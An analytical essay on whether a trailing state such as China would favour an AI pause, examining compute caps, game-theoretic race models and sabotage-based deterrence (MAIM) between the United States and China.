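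The effect on the gap also depends on where each side has to stop. Gan assumes that both countries stop at their current level, which preserves the American lead in models. A treaty could instead set a common ceiling at the leader's current level and let everyone else keep training until they reached it. Going by Gan's numbers, China would then catch up in about a year.

A common ceiling would answer much of the complaint that a pause locks China into second place, and it would still deny the United States a victory. The United States would lose its lead in models but keep its lead in chips, so it would restart from a stronger position than China if the pause ended. Chinese negotiators would prefer the ceiling because it would erase the American lead in models, and American negotiators would presumably prefer to halt in place for the same reason.

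Middle powers have less at stake in the choice between a ceiling and a halt in place, since they had no prospect of coming first. A ceiling would suit them slightly better, because they could go on copying the leaders for years.

### When methods improve under a compute cap

Many proposals limit the computing power a developer may use, because inspectors can count chips more easily than ideas. The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models.

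*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that this measure tracks capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote it in December 2026 in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits on AI development. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a detailed account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. He thought a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

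If he is right, a cap at that level might stop very little. A lower cap would work for a while and then lose its effect. If better methods tripled what a given amount of computing achieves each year, a treaty would have to cut its cap to a ninth of the original level within two years to keep capability constant.

Lower caps could still be effective despite this evidence. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a claim about "most" models allows for the strongest to have used more computation. He supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If this year's new methods cut the computation needed to a third, matching that model would still take 10²⁶ operations, and a cap somewhat below that would prevent it.

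Some methods also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A cap on the size of runs would hold back progress from such methods too.

A cap on the size of training runs could appeal to a trailing state because that state can reach the limit too. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, Huawei's Horinger site, with the equivalent of 81,000 such chips, could complete a run at a cap of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Colossus 2 could do it in under three, but its owner would still be bound by the same cap.

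The same arithmetic makes hidden projects more plausible. A site a tenth the size of Horinger could finish the run in a year. Plan A would have developers publish their new methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. As backslashN observes, that assumption fails if smaller, unmonitored groups are enough. Publishing the leader's methods during a pause would then spread them faster to anyone who was cheating.

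A cap on training runs would still leave the leader better placed to find new methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. With equal labour, seven times the computing would make American progress about 2.4 times as fast as Chinese progress. China could therefore remain behind under an equal cap, and how far behind would depend mostly on how quickly American methods spread.

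Pachocki would base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Such limits would account for many improvements in methods that a count of operations misses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

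But pretraining loss doesn't capture what models learn after pretraining. By Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 on a general index of capability, compared with GPT-4.5's 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would help, but add that developers could game it.

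Another approach is to cap the share of computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap beginning in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would apply to the experiments that produce better methods as well as the final training runs. Even if both countries accepted it, the United States would still have far more computing power for research than China. China would gain about a year to negotiate or prepare, but would still expect to finish second.

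## What models of the race say about leaders and trailing states

A state that wants a pause may still want to cheat once one is in place. Formal models of the AI race are mostly about whether a state would hold back when its rival does, and some suggest that the trailing state would be harder to restrain.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented an early and influential model. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows a team down, so every team has a reason to take less care than its rivals.

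Suppose two teams are racing to build AI. Each team's score is its skill minus its level of safety, and the higher score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. For each team, a safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing. If the leader is ahead in skill by Δ and sets its safety at *S*, the trailing team can win by setting its own safety just below *S* − Δ. Doing so is worth almost *S* − Δ to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth *S*(1 − *e*). The trailing team therefore undercuts the leader whenever *S* is greater than Δ/*e*.

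With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader must cut its safety to 0.3 to be sure of winning, which means accepting a 70% chance of disaster. If losing were half as bad, it could raise its safety to 0.6. The trailing team never wins in this example, but its willingness to take risks determines how dangerous the race is.

The leader here knows exactly how far ahead it is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The example suggests why, since a leader that learns its lead is only 0.1 has to cut safety to 0.1. Openness probably helps most when it reveals a large gap. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied states that have unequal capabilities and cannot fully observe them. In a study for RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General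 Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon include this paper in the work on how changing what rivals know can help them cooperate.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

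Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how people played. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, but this result came from an exploratory analysis of 338 people's choices and was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The opponent's previous move predicted unsafe choices much more reliably, since people tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own. A player's risk-taking could harm only that player, so the experiment left out harm to others, the feature that matters most for a treaty.

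Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical number of firms, each firm races even though it expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. If the same holds for states, middle powers that start their own programmes for fear of being left behind could make the race worse for everyone, including themselves.

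### When equal rivals can cooperate

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, every team builds AI and decides only how carefully to do so. In Katzke and Futerman's, states can choose not to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival, so being at a rival's mercy is as bad for them as losing control of their own AI.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. The United States therefore builds, because 10% is the smaller danger. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building to 5%, holding back would be the safer choice. This is why they call the race a trust dilemma.

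They illustrate it with a table in which a mutual halt is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. Racing alone is worth 2 and halting alone is worth 0. (The printed table seems to have those last two figures swapped.) With these payoffs, a state should halt if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because the table gives victory very little value. A government that wanted to dominate the world, or just to be much richer, would value racing alone at more than 2 and might value it at more than 10. The two states also have identical payoffs, so the table cannot show whether a trailing state would want a halt more than the leader would.

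Abraham and colleagues work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a problem of trust. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the shared danger. Countries moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

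(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.2, it is 2.4. If the harm from the shared danger, *c*, is less than 2.4, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is greater, both can keep to the baseline, because neither gains by accelerating alone. But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large *c* is, because once one country has accelerated, its rival cannot avoid the harm by going slowly.

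The RAND researchers also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat is a strong deterrent when AGI is probably many rounds away and mutual restraint leaves both better off in the meantime than mutual acceleration. When both countries expect AGI very soon, the threat is weak because little time remains to carry it out. An agreement may therefore be easier to keep if the countries reach it early.

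Other models produce a race because of how they treat catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out catastrophe, so slowing down alone always makes a state less secure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes the harm from catastrophe, but increasing that harm does not change the point at which states start racing. It only means that more of the races they enter can be expected to do them more harm than good. If a state expects its rival to race anyway, it faces the shared disaster whether or not it races itself, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision.

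*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round model in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

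### A model with a leader and a trailing state

Real rivals are unequal, and accelerating does not help them equally. A country with a 90% chance of winning can add at most ten points by cutting corners, whereas one with a 10% chance could add far more. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build this inequality into a model of two states that each choose to race or to pause. The model has five quantities:

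- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, which combines computing power, research progress and wealth.
- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less an advantage in capability counts.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A state that loses safely receives 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. It falls on both states.
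- *s* is a state's level of safety (and not, as in the earlier inequality comparing a pause with a race, the value of the present balance of power). It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means that a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In data from more than 2,700 of them, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control.

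If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − *s*)/σ). If state *i* wins with probability *p*, and *j* is its rival, then *i* can expect

*p*[*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

The first half covers the case where *i* wins, and the second half covers the case where the rival wins. In both cases, whether the outcome is safe or catastrophic depends on how careful the winner was.

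Suppose *W* is 1 and Δ and σ are both 0.1. If both states pause, the leader wins with probability 0.73 and the trailing state with probability 0.27. Racing while the other state pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. The leader's probability of winning therefore rises to 0.92 if only the leader races, and the trailing state's rises to 0.62 if only the trailing state races.

For the trailing state, keeping to a mutual pause is therefore worth 0.27. Racing alone is worth 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is about 0.53 if catastrophe is no worse than defeat (*C* = 0). The trailing state keeps the pause only if *C* is at least about 2.79, so that catastrophe costs nearly three times what victory is worth. For the leader, the pause is worth 0.73 and racing alone 0.92 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). It keeps the pause once *C* reaches about 0.39. In general, a state keeps to a mutual pause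 when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *r* − 1

where *r* is its rival's chance of winning if both pause. The trailing state's threshold is higher because its rival is the favourite.

A state might also pause while its rival races, because it would rather lose than risk causing a catastrophe itself. The leader does this once *C* reaches about 4.31, and the trailing state does it once *C* reaches about 13.4. These thresholds produce four possible outcomes, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how large the gap is between the two states.

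| Outcome | What the states do | *C* when Δ = 0.1 | *C* when Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 2.79 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 4.31 | Above 3.56 |

In much of the Preemption range, the leader would keep a pause if the trailing state did too. At Δ = 0.1 and *C* = 2, for example, it races only because it knows that the trailing state will. Subversion, where only the trailing state races, requires a gap of more than about 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, racing alone raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader accepts this because it is still the favourite and would rather not run a 15% risk of catastrophe itself.

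### Why the trailing state is harder to hold

These results seem to reverse Alexander's remark about the losing side. The trailing state will keep to a pause only if catastrophe is about seven times as bad as it would have to be for the leader to do so. But "pausing" in this model means that both sides develop superintelligence with maximum safety, so "safe development" describes it better. One side still wins, and 73% of the time it is the leader. The trailing state wanted a pause to prevent its rival's victory, but under this kind of pause that victory is still the most likely outcome.

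Both states do prefer mutual safe development to a mutual race, because racing leaves their chances of winning unchanged but exposes each to a 15% risk of catastrophe. Even here, the leader gains more from avoiding a race. Its gain is 0.11 + 0.15*C*, compared with 0.04 + 0.15*C* for the trailing state, because the leader is more likely to win and so a catastrophe is more likely to deprive it of a victory.

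Making defeat less damaging weakens a trailing state's interest in a complete halt, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it makes that state easier to hold to safe development. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the trailing state's threshold drops from 2.79 to 1.65, because the state has less to gain by winning. An American promise of restraint might therefore help secure an agreement on safety standards.

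Narrowing the gap helps too. If the two states were level, both would keep to safe development once *C* passed 1.59. Roussel and colleagues describe Preemption as dominant near parity, but in their formulas racing is the only stable outcome over a smaller range of costs at parity than at Δ = 0.1. Even so, a race that has already started can persist until *C* reaches almost 9, because neither state dares to slow down alone. A common ceiling that let China draw level would make it less likely to cheat, provided both countries trusted each other enough to stop there.

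The figures are sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the trailing state's threshold to 1.19, because extra speed helps less when the distance to superintelligence is more uncertain. The safety level also sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, it would give a smaller gain in speed, but the trailing state's threshold would still rise to about 4.75. Real shortcuts might save a lot of time at little risk, or little time at great risk, and the model cannot represent either case.

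### A halt that nobody wins

A pause in the ordinary sense has different payoffs, because neither state builds superintelligence while it lasts. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, models this case. If neither side builds, nothing changes, and the post gives that outcome a value of 0. Let victory be worth 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −*D*, and let *q* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. A state that breaks the halt has no competitor, so it expects (1 − *q*) − *qD*. It does better to keep the halt when

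*q* > 1/(1 + *D*)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough to cancel the expected gain from winning. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that no agreement could hold unless the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". That would be right only if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good. One reader objected that the harm and the benefit might be of similar size, since a winner could shape the whole future and a rapid victory might save an ageing ruler from death. This objection is hard to rule out because governments have never had to put numbers on either.

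The threshold is the same for both states, because a state's odds in a race don't matter when it is the only one running. The odds do affect which state wants the halt. Suppose the leader would win a race 80% of the time and *D* is 9. The leader prefers a race to a mutual halt if the chance of losing control is below about 6%. The trailing state prefers the halt whatever that chance is. Between 6% and 10%, both want the halt but would break it if they could, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10%, each would keep the halt if it trusted the other to do the same.

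Adding this kind of halt to Roussel and colleagues' model allows a direct comparison with safe development. The table makes that comparison using the same values as before (*W* = 1, *s* = 0.85, and Δ and σ both 0.1) and a halt worth 0.5 to each state. Each entry is the cost of catastrophe that a state requires.

| | Leader | Trailing state |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers mutual safe development to a race | Any cost | Any cost |
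| Keeps to safe development if its rival does | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| Prefers a mutual halt to a race | 0.81 | Any cost |
| Keeps to a halt if its rival does | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Alexander is therefore right that the trailing state is the one that wants a halt in which nobody wins. But both states need a good deal of fear to keep to it. Compared with safe development, a halt is slightly easier for the trailing state to keep to and much harder for the leader.

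The last row assumes that a cheat always wins, which overstates a trailing state's chances. It would have to catch up before it could pull ahead, and the leader might notice and restart the race that the trailing state had wanted to stop. Suppose a secret Chinese project had a 60% chance of beating a United States that resumed racing, while a secret American project had a 90% chance of beating China. China would then keep the halt if *C* were above 0.07, but the United States would keep it only if *C* were above 1.77. On these numbers, the leader is more likely to cheat.

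### A leader that waits

Apart from the repeated games, the models so far involve a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms can advance AI. A disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research, and the risk tends to grow with the gap. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at a lower rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

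In the cooperative equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the trailing firm races at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may stop or slow down to wait for it. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up, they advance together at the speed of that research. The trailing firm adds no danger by racing, because the risk depends only on the most capable AI. It also has a reason to hurry, because the longer the leader would have to wait, the less attractive waiting is to it.

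Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous a race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single hazard rate. If the rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level at the edge of safety cannot keep pacing for ever. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these boundaries, either can happen. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

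At a hazard rate of 0.9, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the trailing firm to do after catching up. In one example, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by waiting first, so it races. If it expected the rival to stop once it caught up, it would wait. By the same logic, China could make an American slowdown more likely by convincing Washington that it would stop after catching up.

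A leader will not always wait, even when pacing is possible. If safety research is far behind, waiting would take too long, so the leader never stops racing. Pacing is also harder when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Pacing suits a contest in which finishing second is still worthwhile, because a leader that expected to dominate the world by finishing first would have much more to lose by waiting.

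### Which assumptions decide the result

The models differ most importantly in whether anybody wins while both sides hold back. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will certainly build AGI, and in Roussel and colleagues' model somebody wins even when both states pause. A trailing state gets little from holding back in either model. In the LessWrong post and Katzke and Futerman's work, the states considered build nothing, so the rival cannot win.

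This explains an apparent contradiction between two of the models. Katzke and Futerman treat defeat and loss of control as equally bad, which corresponds to *C* = 0 and *W* = 1 in Roussel and colleagues' model. With those values and a gap of 0.1, Roussel and colleagues' model produces an unavoidable race, while Katzke and Futerman find that both states would hold back if they trusted each other. In Katzke and Futerman's model, victory is valuable mainly because it protects a state from its rival, and a mutual halt already does that.

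The models also differ in whose behaviour causes the catastrophe. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one reckless country is enough to bring catastrophe on both, so no level of danger could persuade a country to hold back alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's carelessness matters, so a state that holds back alone lowers the risk by its own chance of winning, and a leader that is frightened enough will hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a trailing firm can race without adding any danger until it reaches the front. A treaty that let China catch up would look dangerous in Roussel and colleagues' model if China cut corners on the way and then won, but harmless in Fudenberg and Koh's.

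Almost all of these models assume that both sides see the danger the same way. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both leave differing perceptions to later work, but such differences matter a great deal to whether trailing states would favour a pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures; polls of Americans; and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, which 28 countries signed that year. Their shorter essay on the same model, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), concedes that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk.

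Most of that evidence concerns Western opinion. Judging by the thresholds, Chinese opinion seems to matter more for an agreement on safe development, because such an agreement requires the trailing state to fear catastrophe most. For a halt in which nobody wins the race, China's fear of defeat might be enough to make it want an agreement, so rising alarm in the United States would do more to bring one about.

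## What a trailing state can do instead of seeking a pause

A trailing state needs the leader's agreement to get a pause but can take other steps alone, so a government that would welcome a pause may put little effort into seeking one. A near rival such as China could keep racing and copying, or stop first in the hope that the leader follows. It could also threaten to sabotage the leader's projects, or go to war before the leader finishes.

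The table compares a mutual pause with the options short of war. As before, it assumes for illustration that the near rival has a 20% chance of winning, that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that the present balance of power is worth 0.5. Sabotage has an even chance of stopping the leader and preserving that balance, but retaliation lowers the saboteur's payoff by 0.1 whether or not the sabotage works.

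| Near rival's choice | Value if defeat is worth 0 | Value if defeat is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race and copy | 0.16 | 0.544 |
| Stop alone while the leader continues | 0 | 0.48 |
| Sabotage the leader | 0.23 | 0.422 |

A state close behind the leader should keep racing if it could tolerate losing. If it expects losing to be ruinous and the leader refuses a pause, its next best choice is sabotage. The states with the most reason to seek a pause therefore also have the most reason to use force.

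### Racing on or stopping first

A trailing state can race and copy without anyone's permission, and doing so leaves its other options open, since a country with strong laboratories can still negotiate later. Its own researchers can also help it judge how far the leader has got. But a near rival that relies on copying may spend years and a great deal of money and still come second.

A trailing state could gain by stopping first if the leader were likely enough to follow. If defeat is worth nothing, the near rival gets 0.5 when the leader follows and 0 when it doesn't, so stopping beats racing if the leader is more than 32% likely to follow. But a leader without a competitor has more to gain by going on. With the same 20% chance of catastrophe, finishing alone is worth 0.8 to it, compared with 0.64 in a contested race and 0.5 in a pause. With nobody chasing it, the leader might well slow down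 and take more care, but it would have little reason to stop.

Stopping alone might make sense for a near rival that expects to lose anyway and could tolerate losing, if the leader then slowed down and took more care. It would have little appeal for a government that fears for its own survival. At *d* = 0.6, stopping alone becomes better than racing if it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to below about 9%. That is a lot to expect from a few months of extra care, especially if superintelligence is very difficult to control. The leader would also have to believe that its rival had really stopped, and a Chinese announcement would look the same whether or not a secret project continued.

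### Fighting before the balance shifts

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. James Fearon explained such wars in 1995 as a commitment problem, and Robert Powell argued in 2006 that the same problem explains several other kinds of war. Fighting is wasteful, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. They may fail if the settlement depends on a promise that one side will later be strong enough to break.

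Suppose that everything the two states might fight over is worth 1, and that the trailing state has a 40% chance of taking it all if it fights now. If each state would lose 0.15 from the war itself, fighting is worth 0.25 to the trailing state (0.40 − 0.15) and 0.45 to the leader (0.60 − 0.15). Any lasting division that gave the trailing state between 0.25 and 0.55 would therefore be better for both than a war.

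Once the leader has superintelligence, however, the trailing state can no longer threaten it and may have to accept about 0.05. The leader can promise 0.30 today, but nothing would make it keep that promise after it had won. The trailing state therefore compares 0.25 from fighting now with 0.05 from waiting, and it fights, although both sides would have preferred the promised division.

The leader could try to compensate the trailing state in advance, for example with trade concessions or territory. This could work only if enough of the total value arrives before the balance of power shifts. Even if the leader gave up everything until then, that period would have to account for at least 21% of what is at stake to make waiting worth 0.25. That is possible when power shifts over a generation, but probably not if superintelligence is two years away and would let its owner dominate for decades.

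A pause removes the shift in power that makes fighting attractive. If neither side's capability changes, the trailing state could still get 0.25 by fighting next year, so the leader still has a reason to honour a division that gives the trailing state 0.30. The trailing state does not need to trust the leader's good intentions. But if chip production were shifting the balance during the pause, or if the pause had an end date and the leader was better prepared to restart, the trailing state would again fear that the leader would not honour the division later.

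Governments have considered preventive attacks on new technology before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In both cases, a stronger country would have attacked a weaker one to stop it from catching up. A state trailing in AI would instead be attacking a stronger country that was about to become even stronger.

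A weaker attacker should expect heavier losses from war. In the example, once the trailing state's losses exceed 0.35, fighting is worth less than the 0.05 it would get by waiting. Its losses in a nuclear exchange with the United States would surely be greater than that. China therefore has good reason to look for a way to stop American AI projects that would do it less harm than war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

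Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open sabotage, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

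"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the United States and China already deter each other from seeking AI dominance through the threat of sabotage. Frontier AI depends on large, conspicuous and fragile facilities, so a state that tries to win outright must assume that its rivals will interfere before it finishes. This deterrence requires a shared understanding of the danger but no treaty. It might produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, which would give a trailing state much of what it wants from a pause.

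The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja call American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme the closer comparison. The threat could work even if the victim never learned who had carried out the sabotage.

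To keep this standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to tell each other which activities would provoke which responses, and to build large data centres far from cities. Rivals should also agree not to fortify AI projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. Inspections could help them distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion.

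### Whether the threat would stop a leader

A saboteur has to know when to act, and Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments may watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but a new algorithm could matter just as much and leave little that a satellite could detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might miss the next such advance completely, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and attack without good reason.

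Arnold also doubts that spies could follow work spread across many laboratories or report a sudden breakthrough in time. The spying itself could cause trouble, because information about a rival's progress often also shows how to copy it. If each side expects the other to strike on suspicion, each has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The first point is fair, but it does not show that advertising a threat of sabotage makes the race safer. The second relies on forecasts that nobody can test yet, and a few months could be very little time for an intelligence agency to notice the change, persuade its government and prepare a response.

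Another difficulty is deciding what should trigger sabotage. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line, since everyone recognises a nuclear attack. AI research, by contrast, becomes automated gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja think that some ambiguity is tolerable, and even useful. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

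A leader might keep racing even if it believed the threat of sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its programme whether it halts it or has it sabotaged. In the running example, a leader gets 0.5 by stopping and 0.64 by racing without interference. If successful sabotage only returned the leader to 0.5, it would risk nothing by racing. If successful sabotage also did lasting damage worth 0.1, the leader would stop only if it thought the sabotage was at least 58% likely to succeed. To work, a threat therefore has to be either very reliable or quite destructive, and destructive threats are the most likely to start a war.

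Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can help even when it fails to deter. It could slow the leader, force it to spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. That is reasonable, but delay helps a trailing state only if the state can use the time to catch up or negotiate.

The leader might also protect its projects. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most extreme form of protection, moving data centres deep underground, and find it unattractive. Construction could take three to five times as long, total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere before the site opened. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that fortified its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

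Ordinary computer security is harder to treat as a provocation, because a company has many innocent reasons to want it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends enough security to keep out well-financed terrorists but not the most capable states. This would deliberately leave American companies exposed to Chinese intelligence, which would be very difficult to defend in Congress. If security improved anyway, trailing states would find it harder to copy or sabotage the companies' AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of doing either.

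On escalation, Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say the coercive act is the attempt to dominate everyone else, and sabotage is self-defence. Each government could sincerely believe it was defending itself. The government under attack would still have to decide how to respond, perhaps with little idea of how far the attacker meant to go.

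China would also be vulnerable in an exchange of sabotage. It has far fewer chips than the United States, and export controls would make its losses harder to replace, so it might stop an American project and still end up further behind.

### What the threat does to the chances of a pause

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that each side would continue in secret if nobody could check. But they do not expect a standoff based on sabotage to last for decades. They think states would accept inspections to protect their projects from attack, and might eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits.

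The war example shows how a threat could bring a reluctant leader to negotiate. If the trailing state does nothing, the leader wins and keeps 0.95, but if it attacks, the leader gets 0.45. A pause that leaves the trailing state with 0.30 gives the leader 0.70. The leader therefore prefers the pause once it thinks an attack is more than 50% likely, even if it does not fear losing control of its own AI.

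Threats could also help to enforce a pause. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Like MAIM, this proposal assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. States able to disable a project could therefore use that threat to enforce a treaty or as an alternative to one.

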